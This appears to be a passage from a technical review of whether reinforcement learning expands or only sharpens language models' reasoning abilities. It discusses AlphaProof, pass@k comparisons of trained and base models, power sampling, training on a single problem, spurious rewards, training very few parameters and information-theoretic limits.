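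Reinforcement learning then needed problems to practise on. Self-play from an empty board generates an endless supply of Go positions, but mathematics has no single starting point from which all problems follow. Hubert and colleagues used a language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. This took around 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), more than the 80,000 for the main reinforcement learning run.

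AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, so it could earn a reward even when the statement was a faulty translation. The training program gave priority to new problems and those AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and lowered the priority of those AlphaProof kept failing. This kept much of the practice near the network's current level, as playing an evenly matched opponent does in Go.

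The final network solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad with 300 search simulations each. Earlier checkpoints could not reach that rate even with far more search. This is evidence that reinforcement learning expanded the network's capabilities within the budgets that Hubert and colleagues tested, which measured the amount of search rather than the number of independent attempts.

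For problems that remained unsolved, AlphaProof went through another round of reinforcement learning on the target problem itself. A language model generated hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results, and AlphaProof trained on these together with the original. It can earn rewards on the easier variants when it earns none on the target, so it can still learn. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems after two to three days of this training on each. One was the hardest of the competition, which only five contestants solved. Together with a separate system for geometry, AlphaProof scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

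The variants' contribution beyond extra computing is harder to determine. On 258 past Olympiad problems, search alone solved 33.2% with 2 TPU-minutes per problem and 43.7% with 12 TPU-hours. Training on variants raised this to 58.3% but used 500 TPU-days per problem, 1,000 times as much computing as the longer search. Search had gained about 4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in computing. At that rate, it would have solved about 56% with 500 TPU-days. Such gains often slow down, so the variants may have achieved something that search could not, but these figures do not establish it.

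### Could a language model learn from experience alone?

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI systems should now learn mainly from their own interaction with the world. They write that high-quality human data is running out and cannot contain discoveries nobody has made yet, while an agent's own experience can improve as the agent does. They also argue that rewards based on human opinion limit an agent to strategies its judges can appreciate. They prefer rewards based on measured results, such as a student's exam scores or the strength of a new material.

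Silver and Sutton use AlphaProof as one of their main examples, describing it as starting from about 100,000 human proofs and generating 100 million more. Their description omits the 300 billion tokens of pretraining and the million translated problems. AlphaProof is therefore better evidence that reinforcement learning can go far beyond its demonstrations than that it can work without human data. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents like AlphaZero never moved from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones.

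Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, reply that learning from experience alone is not yet practical for language models. There are so many possible outputs that a randomly initialised model would almost never earn a reward. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, for example, it would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. Even random play in Go produces a winner, and so a reward to learn from, whereas random tokens almost always form a wrong answer. Competing against a copy of itself would not help the language model if a checker gave both copies zero. Many language tasks, such as writing an essay or giving legal advice, also lack an exact checker.

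This is a strong objection to starting from random weights, but Silver and Sutton do not propose that. They think current technology already provides a good enough foundation for agents that learn from experience. They disagree with the prerequisite view about whether that foundation limits what an agent can eventually learn. Results from Go cannot settle this for language models, because AlphaGo Zero needed no such foundation. Shen and colleagues therefore use language models trained on chess to test how good the pretrained model has to be.

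## Comparing trained models with their starting points by repeated sampling

Researchers can test what reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained language model by comparing the model's pass@k before and after it. If the training taught the model to solve new problems, the trained model should stay ahead however many attempts both models get. Yue and colleagues found that the starting model usually caught up and then moved ahead as the number of attempts grew.

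### The experiment

In mathematics, Yue and colleagues tested four base models: Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and LLaMA-3.1 with 8 billion. They compared each with a version that another team had trained by GRPO on two standard sets of mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. The six test benchmarks ranged from school word problems to AIME 2024, a US competition with 30 problems. Base and trained models received the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. Both were sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens, and a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least likely ones. The researchers drew 128 attempts per problem on most of the larger benchmarks and 1,024 on the smaller ones.

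The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a benchmark that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. Two other trained models, chosen for their strong results on AIME, began with a much larger lead over their base models but also lost it. In programming and on problems with images, the starting models had already gone through instruction tuning, and they also overtook the trained ones.

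The trained models solved few problems that their starting models had not. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 competition problems, and measured it as the run went on (all figures are percentages):

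| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 / pass@256 | Similar unseen problems: pass@1 / pass@256 | MATH500: pass@1 / pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by 2 points. On similar unseen problems, pass@1 rose by only 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4.

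*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, had already reported this pattern for one instruction-tuned model on two mathematics benchmarks. It concluded that training had made correct answers more frequent without improving the model's fundamental abilities.

### How the curves cross

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts, and the trained model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Training raises pass@1 from 0.02 to 0.45 but lowers pass@256 from 0.99 to 0.50. The base model has the higher pass@k from k = 35 onward.

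At k = 256, the improvement on the first problem barely raises the score, because a 2% success rate already made at least one correct answer almost certain. The loss of the second problem counts in full. Pass@k at large k therefore changes little when a model becomes more reliable, but it is very sensitive to problems whose success rate drops to nearly zero.

Real models also improve on some problems and get worse on others after training. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) tested trained models and their starting models on 1,060 competition problems, with 128 attempts at each. One starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL, the model trained from it, solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. Across the whole set, ProRL never solved 33 problems that its starting model had solved at least once, but solved 11 that its starting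 model never had. A second trained model, DeepScaleR, lost 33 and gained 12. ProRL and DeepScaleR led their starting models by 11 and 8 points at k = 1, but both trailed by about 2 points at k = 128.

Over 99% of the attempts on the lost problems ended with a properly presented answer, so formatting errors and running out of space do not explain the losses. More than half of the attempts gave the same wrong answer. When the success rate is low, some problems will go unsolved by chance, but in an earlier test of ProRL, 13 of the 22 lost problems stayed unsolved through 4,352 attempts each.

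Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* why ordinary training does so little to prevent such losses. With eight rollouts per problem, a single success suggests a success rate of around one in eight, at which pass@256 is already almost 1. Further updates on that problem cannot raise its pass@256, but they continue to concentrate the model on the solutions it favours. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

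Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but a larger number of losses on other problems hid these gains in the average. The count of gains needs a correction for luck. A problem that the base model solves 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, so a second batch of attempts from the base model would solve some of these problems too. Even so, crossing curves show only that losses outnumbered gains within the sampling budget, not that training added nothing.

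### Lucky guesses

Lucky guesses become more likely as the number of attempts grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, on which the starting model reached a pass@k of 1 after 8,192 attempts. Random guessing among those 30 answers would have a 99% chance of solving each problem at least once in 128 attempts. If a base model's guesses are more varied than the trained model's, guessing alone could make their pass@k curves cross.

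Yue and colleagues foresaw this objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On the school word problems, the base model solved 25 of these and reasoned soundly at least once on 24 of them. The trained model did so on 23 of 25. On AIME, they removed the problems that the base model could occasionally answer without writing any reasoning. The base model then had a sound solution to five of the six rarely solved problems that they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. These samples are small, but the programming results are stronger evidence because code almost never passes a full set of tests by luck. The curves crossed there as well.

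Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked reasoning on a much larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, is calculated like pass@k but counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. A separate 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each solution several times.

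Wen and colleagues compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with a version trained by the DAPO recipe. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the base model caught up in ordinary pass@K, but the trained model kept a clear lead in CoT-Pass@K up to K = 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because that competition took place after the base model's training data was collected. The models differed little on two easier benchmarks, because the base model found sound solutions to most problems within a few attempts. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement even in CoT-Pass@K. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because Minerva has physics problems and free-form answers, while the training set consisted of mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

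The judge's mistakes matter more as K grows, because one wrongly accepted solution is enough to count a problem as solved. If the base model reaches the right answer 50 times by bad reasoning and the judge accepts 1% of bad solutions, the problem has a 39% chance of being counted as solved. Such errors would favour the base model, so the measured gap on AIME would be smaller than the true one. A judge that rejects sound but untidy solutions would have the opposite effect, since base models often write less orderly text. Wen and colleagues reported results under three rules, which accepted a solution if one, most or all of the judgments on it were favourable, and they confirmed some of the hardest cases by hand.

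Their results make guessing a good explanation for the crossing on AIME, at least for this pair of models. Guessing explains much less of the crossing in programming.

Dragoi and colleagues propose another remedy, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. On five types of problem that differed from the training data, the starting model solved 14.9% of problems at least a fifth of the time and 1.1% at least four-fifths of the time. After GRPO, the figures were 22.7% and 12.0%. A high threshold removes lucky guesses, but it measures reliability, which sharpening also improves. It therefore cannot show whether the training did more than sharpen.

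### Lost diversity

A trained model may reason better in each attempt and still gain less from extra attempts, because it keeps repeating one approach. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's. This only partly answers the objection, because a higher temperature makes each token choice more random without necessarily bringing back an approach that training has suppressed.

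Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the strategies a model used before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. They sampled 16 solutions to each of 240 questions from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and 16 more from the trained model, then used a language model to group the solutions by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16. On one programming question, all 16 base solutions compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's solutions used binary search, a faster method. These results show a large change in which strategies the model prefers, but not that the strategies missing from the base samples were new to it, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the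 time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

An experiment in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* suggests that a model can gain single-attempt accuracy without losing as much of its ability to solve problems over many attempts. The experiment used a 4-billion-parameter base model to generate solutions but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's. This combination solved 18.4% of AIME problems on a single attempt, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Within 256 attempts, it solved 67.5%, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

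On some problems, though, training has narrowed more than the model's choice of opening. Yang took problems that ProRL could no longer solve and gave it the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution from its starting model, nearly the whole solution. ProRL still reached the right answer in only 17% of attempts. In one case it found the key step, then expressed doubt and returned to its usual wrong answer.

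### What low perplexity can hide

Yue and colleagues offered a second kind of evidence that the trained model's solutions already existed in the base model. They measured how well the base model predicted those solutions, using perplexity:

exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)),

where x is the problem, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the solution, and P is the base model's probability for each token. A lower value means better prediction. For two AIME problems, they took 16 solutions from each model. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's solutions matched the lower part of the range for its own. They concluded that the base model was highly likely to generate such solutions.

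However, perplexity is an average over tokens, and a long solution can contain a lot of predictable text, such as restatements of the question and routine algebra. Suppose the base model gives 990 tokens of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.99 each and the other ten a probability of 0.01 each. The solution's perplexity is only about 1.06, but the base model would choose all ten unlikely tokens just once in 10²⁰ attempts on average, and those tokens might be the ones that decide the method. A solution in which every token had a probability of 0.8 would have a higher perplexity, 1.25, without containing any unlikely step.

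The token-substitution experiment gives some reason to take this seriously, because the two models' first choices differed at only about 4% of positions, and substituting those tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. An average over all positions could easily miss such sparse changes. But a token that is not the base model's first choice may still be a fairly likely second choice, so the experiment does not show that the base model could not have produced the important steps. Repeated sampling tests directly whether it could, which makes it better evidence than perplexity on this question.

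### Unfamiliar benchmarks, longer runs and more attempts

The MATH500 results look better for reinforcement learning than the others in the table above. The training problems came from a different collection, and after 150 steps the trained model was still ahead at k = 256, by 97.2% to 96.2%. Yue and colleagues tried five other reinforcement learning algorithms, and all of them were also ahead at k = 256. If the curves cross on this benchmark, they therefore do so beyond 256 attempts. But the one-point lead amounts to only five of the 500 problems, and it had gone by step 300.

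The models in the study were also small by current standards, and the training runs were short. Yue and colleagues found that pass@256 fell as training continued, which suggests that more of the same training would not have helped. Increasing the number of rollouts from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained model. Neither result provides much evidence about longer training on more varied problems.

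Later studies have tested more models and more attempts. Yang first used a new set of 1,000 problems to retest the four trained models behind most of Yue and colleagues' mathematics results. All four fell behind their base models at between 25 and 74 attempts. Only the 7-billion-parameter model's deficit was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The other three trailed by about 2 points or less at 128 attempts, a difference small enough for a test on 1,000 problems to miss.

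Yang also found that the limit on response length can change the result. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR stayed ahead of its starting model at every k tested. With 32,000 tokens, the two models' curves clearly crossed on the same 1,000 problems. The shorter limit had cut off 31% of the starting model's attempts and 12% of DeepScaleR's, and each counted as a failure. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) had the same problem. Training lowered the pass@256 of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 0.512 to 0.483, but a 4-billion-parameter model seemed to lose nothing. A limit of about 4,000 tokens had cut off 21.6% of the larger model's attempts before training and 1.2% after.

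When models had enough room to finish their answers, the results differed between them. In Yang's test on 1,060 problems, DeepScaleR and ProRL, both with 1.5 billion parameters, fell behind their starting models between about 10 and 60 attempts. ProRL's developers had designed it to show the benefits of prolonged training, so a long run does not by itself prevent the starting model from overtaking the trained one. Of two 7-billion-parameter models, one stayed ahead of its starting model at every number of attempts up to 128, and the other ended level with its own.

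To see what happens beyond a few hundred attempts, Yang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model by GRPO in four separate runs and tested each on 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. But the gaps at 4,096 attempts were only 10 to 17 problems, and none was statistically significant. They were also very small compared with the 23 points that one run had gained with a single attempt.

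Cheng and colleagues used larger models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, and 1,024 attempts per problem. In mathematics, training again most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024. On BoxNet, a task on which the base model rarely succeeded, training on mathematics raised the larger model's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On one programming benchmark, adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024. They argue that training changes how often the model uses each strategy, so pass@k can rise or fall at large k without the model learning a new strategy.

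*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* found that RL expanded what tool-using agents could do on one type of task. On that task, the trained agent did slightly worse than its starting point on a single attempt (0.335 against 0.363) but 4 points better at k = 64. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reported that training on problems near the edge of the model's ability often improved pass@k at both small and large k. But in factual recall, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that the trained models' lead shrank steadily towards k = 256, as Yue and colleagues would expect.

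Much of this variation follows from how often the starting model succeeds. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 school-level problems that a small model, always choosing its most likely token, got right only after training. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 sampled attempts. On problems this easy, training cannot raise pass@k at large k. Clear expansion is more likely on tasks like BoxNet, where the starting model still fails most problems after a thousand attempts.

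### Distillation as a contrast

Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns by imitating a stronger model's written solutions, did extend the range of problems a model could solve. The pass@k of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above the base model's at every k, so repeated sampling can detect an expansion when one occurs. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation brings in new reasoning patterns from the stronger model, while reinforcement learning uses patterns the model already has.

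Yang found a weaker form of the same contrast without a stronger model to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning on 1,405 problems with reference solutions improved the base model only about half as much at k = 1 as GRPO did, but with 4,096 attempts the fine-tuned model still solved 24 more of the 3,000 problems than the base model. However, supervised fine-tuning does not always widen a model's range, and in some experiments it causes the narrowing.

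Distillation also raises the same question about the teacher model. DeepSeek-R1 had itself gone through extensive reinforcement learning, and the comparison does not show whether the useful patterns the student learned by imitating it came from that stage or from DeepSeek-R1's own pretraining.

### What repeated sampling can measure

Repeated sampling measures which problems a model can solve within a given number of attempts, under given settings. This is very useful to a developer about to start a training run, because problems that the model solves once in a few hundred attempts can supply rewards. Estimates do not extend far beyond the number of attempts drawn. A model that fails a problem 1,024 times may still have a success rate of up to about 0.3% on it. Yang points out that success rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 will both usually produce no successes in 256 attempts, but the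 chances of solving the problem within 4,096 attempts are 98% and 4% respectively.

A low pass@k is also poor evidence that the model lacks a skill. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, independently. It will get all 20 right about once in a million attempts, so its pass@1024 is only about 0.1%. If training raises its success rate on each step to 99%, it will solve the problem in 82% of attempts. In practice that would be a dramatic expansion, although the model could already perform every step. To distinguish this case from one in which the model couldn't perform some step, an experimenter has to test the steps individually, as the middle version of the prerequisite view requires.

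A comparison between two particular models also cannot set a limit on reinforcement learning in general. Yue and colleagues criticize current methods and suggest that better exploration and longer interaction with an environment might produce different results. Later evidence supports that caution. In mathematics, for models of up to 32 billion parameters, much of the gain from standard training is sharpening, which fits the strong version of the prerequisite view. That version fits the BoxNet result only if the base model would have caught up with more attempts, and the more attempts it would have needed, the less it matters in practice that the solutions were already possible.

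## How little training is enough to produce the gains

If a base model already solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, getting it to solve the problem regularly may not take much training. Several groups have tried to reproduce the gains of reinforcement learning with no training, a single training problem, meaningless rewards or a handful of trained parameters. Most used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Yue and colleagues found that a small base model can solve nearly all of these given enough attempts.

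### Better sampling from the base model

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, left the model unchanged and altered only how they drew answers from it. If the model assigns probability p(y) to a complete response y, their method draws y with probability proportional to p(y)⁴. A response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This "power sampling" only sharpens the model's existing distribution, and it uses no rewards or correct answers.

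Lowering the temperature differs from power sampling because it sharpens each token choice separately. Suppose first token A leads to one response with a probability of 0.4, and first token B leads to two responses with a probability of 0.3 each. With an exponent of 4, low-temperature sampling weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 0.6⁴, so it picks A 16% of the time. Power sampling with the same exponent weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, so it picks A 61% of the time. Power sampling therefore favours first tokens that lead to one very likely response.

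Nobody can calculate p(y)⁴ for every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their program repeatedly picks a random point in a draft response, rewrites everything after it, and tends to keep the new version if the model gives it a higher probability. The method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after GRPO. Lowering the temperature alone raised the score to 69.0%, about two thirds of GRPO's gain. On a programming benchmark, power sampling beat GRPO by 57.3% to 53.7%, although the GRPO run had trained only on mathematics. Power sampling also beat GRPO on a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, but that GRPO run was weak, barely changing the model's mathematics score and lowering its programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

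Power sampling helped much less on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested it on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. On MATH-500, it raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. On AIME 2024, it scored 9.6%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 23.1% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. Ordinary sampling in this test already used a temperature of 0.6, which left less room for improvement. Power sampling also nearly doubled the share of AIME responses that contained no final answer, so a better sampler might raise accuracy more.

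This failure does not refute the strong version of the prerequisite view. Power sampling favours the responses the model finds most likely, which on hard problems are often not the correct ones that rewards favour. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, was an even simpler intervention, and it raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 13.2%, about 35% of the way to the trained model's score.

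### A single training problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on copies of one problem. The model's MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave almost identical results (73.6% and 35.9%).

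In another problem that worked about as well, the model had to find the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The base model usually got every step right except the last, which was to calculate the cube root of 2,048. The answer used for the reward, 12.8, was slightly wrong, since the root is about 12.7. This problem cannot have taught the model the algebra, geometry and number theory in the tests.

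But a model trained on one problem can still get a lot of training. When trained on the sail problem, the model made 1,024 attempts at each step and took 1,860 steps to reach its best MATH-500 score, for a total of about 1.9 million attempts. Test scores also kept rising long after the model had mastered the training problem.

Wang and colleagues then removed the reward and trained only for more varied token choices. After 20 steps, the model scored 63.4% on MATH-500, so much of the gain on this benchmark doesn't require information about which answers are correct. One likely explanation is that the base model often failed for trivial reasons. On one test problem, it repeated a meaningless word and never gave an answer. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the improvement from training on some single problems, and on the full set, to fixing such failures. The reward still mattered,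 because without it the average over six benchmarks reached only 25.0%.

Other models gained less. Training on the sail problem alone raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 40.8% to 45.8% on MATH-500, while training on the full set raised it to 43.2%. A model that had already learned long reasoning by distillation gained 10.7 points from the sail problem and 19.7 from the full set on another competition benchmark.

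### Random and wrong rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) kept a normal set of training problems but corrupted the rewards. Correct rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 29.1 points. Rewarding only a particular set of wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, rewarding responses at random by 21.4, and rewarding any answer in the right format by 13.8.

Random rewards should cancel out, because they push any kind of response up as often as down. Shao and colleagues trace the gains from random rewards to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, updates stop raising a token's probability once it has gone from 0.01 to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. Clipping could therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off,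 accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others.

This model already had an especially useful habit of writing Python code in its solutions, although it had no way to run the code. It did so in 65% of its solutions, and it was right in 60.9% of those and 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a web page by the same team, reports a gain of 19.4 points from an irrelevant prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that any method claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat prompt changes, which require no training.

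With correct rewards, by contrast, code use rose at first and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words, which Shao and colleagues interpret as a sign of real learning. Correct rewards also had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose problems postdate the models' training data. The other rewards changed the score on that test by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

### Is it only Qwen, or only leaked problems?

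Random and wrong rewards almost never helped the Llama and OLMo models that Shao and colleagues tested. One explanation is that Qwen saw the test problems during pretraining. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward checking, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60%, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. The review also reports that only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated benchmark. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

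Leakage cannot be the whole explanation, because random rewards have produced gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two saved versions of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, one from the end of pretraining and the other from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. They trained both on the same attempts with the same random rewards. When the earlier version had written the attempts, it gained 0.6 points on average over 16 runs and the later version gained 4.5. When the later version had written them, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later version gained 13.7. The best single run raised the later version's score from 13.5% to 80.0%, but a gain that large was unusual.

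In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. A model can therefore improve without valid problems or informative rewards, as long as the prompt brings out a useful way of working that it learned in earlier training.

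The results may then depend on Qwen because of what its developers taught it. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards also helped a Llama model, but only on two types of task. These experiments support the prerequisite view for the skills involved, but they show that a result from one model on one benchmark is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

### Thirteen trained parameters

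Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that even small versions of LoRA matched full training in reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained far fewer parameters. They built fixed directions of change from the model's own weights and random matrices, and used GRPO to learn only how far to move the weights in each one. Every layer can share the same few numbers, so thirteen parameters can alter weights throughout the network, though only along thirteen fixed directions.

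Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, after training that adjusted only 13 parameters. At 16 bits each, those parameters hold 208 bits, about as much as 26 characters of plain text. That is far too little to store arithmetic, so the model must already have had the skill. Morris and colleagues suggest that training mainly changed the style of the answers, for instance by making them longer.

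The size of the gain is less certain. Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 76% in their text but 88.2% in their table of results, where the baselines come from another team. By the second figure, the 13 parameters added only about 3 points. Results on a wider set of tests are more informative. These are average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
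|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 | 50.1 | not reported |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| All (7.6 billion) | 55.2 | 59.5 |

Training 196 parameters recovered 87% of the gain from full training for the instruction-tuned model, but only 29% for the mathematics model, which had more to gain. Training 100,352 parameters recovered 80% of the mathematics model's gain. On AIME 2024, the mathematics model scored 20% with 196 trained parameters and 40% with full training. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach equivalent results.

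Even if the final change to a model is small, it may be hard to find by training only a few parameters. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with very few parameters often gives poor results because rewards are sparse. It first trains a full-sized model, then compresses what that model learned into a few kilobytes. *Structure Over Scale* (2026), however, found that LoRA worked about equally well at several small sizes but collapsed at large ones, which suggests that the form of the update matters as well as its size.

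### What changes inside the model

Studies of full training runs also find that the weights change in simple ways. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) found that the change lay close to a single direction, which could be estimated from the early part of a run. Extending that direction after as little as 15% of the training often matched or beat the complete run on mathematics. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning makes small and relatively sparse changes to the weights. Even a sparse change can involve many weights, since 1% of a 7-billion-parameter model is 70 million weights.

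Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, traced which attention heads mattered for reasoning in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at intervals during training. Attention heads are the parts of a network that move information between positions in the text. Supervised fine-tuning activated many new heads, and most stayed active to the end. GRPO activated few, and these came and went as the reward rose and fell. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mainly makes better use of existing pathways.

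Their interventions give this conclusion only mixed support. Turning off the new heads lowered a small distilled model's AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 26.6% but raised a larger one's from 40.0% to 53.3%. The benchmark has 30 problems, so these are changes of one problem and four. Strengthening the heads that appeared early in one GRPO run improved the base model on one benchmark and made it worse on two others.

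Another approach steers a base model by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activations as it generates text. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* cites work of this kind by Venhoff and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models mainly learn when to use behaviours such as checking and backtracking.

### One bit per attempt

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord offers a reason from information theory for such small changes. He estimates that each token of pretraining supplies at most 16 bits of information at the start and about 3 bits for most of training. A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit for a whole rollout. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for a rollout of 10,000 tokens, and a hundredth of that for a rollout of a million tokens.

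One bit is the maximum because a predictable result carries little information. If the success rate is p, the reward carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 at 10% and about 0.0015 at 1 in 10,000. At zero it is nothing, which is the zero-reward barrier in another form. The essay *bits per sample* makes the related point that reinforcement learning loses twice, because each sample costs more computation and usually carries less information.

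*sft v rl* (2025) reports an estimate by John Schulman of Thinking Machines that a reinforcement learning run with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each supplies at most 320,000 bits of information. At 3 bits per token, pretraining supplies as much from about 107,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Some people infer that reinforcement learning can only bring out what the base model already knows. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes this view and treats the method's success as a puzzle.

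Reinforcement learning can teach new skills even when the rewards supply few bits of information. In its first run, AlphaGo Zero went from random play to superhuman strength over 4.9 million games, whose results supplied at most 4.9 million bits, about 15 times as many as in Schulman's example.

The network learned from its search as well as from the results, but the search used only the rules and the network's own estimates, which the results of earlier games had shaped. The rules already determine the best move in any position, and the hard part is computing it. Mao and colleagues make the same point about mathematics, where the question determines the answer and training can only make that answer easier for the model to extract. The number of bits in the rewards therefore does not limit how much skill a system can build by computation.

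Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points when trained with random rewards, which carry no information about correctness. The amount of information in the rewards is not enough to predict the size of a gain, because the effect of that information depends on what the model can already do with it.

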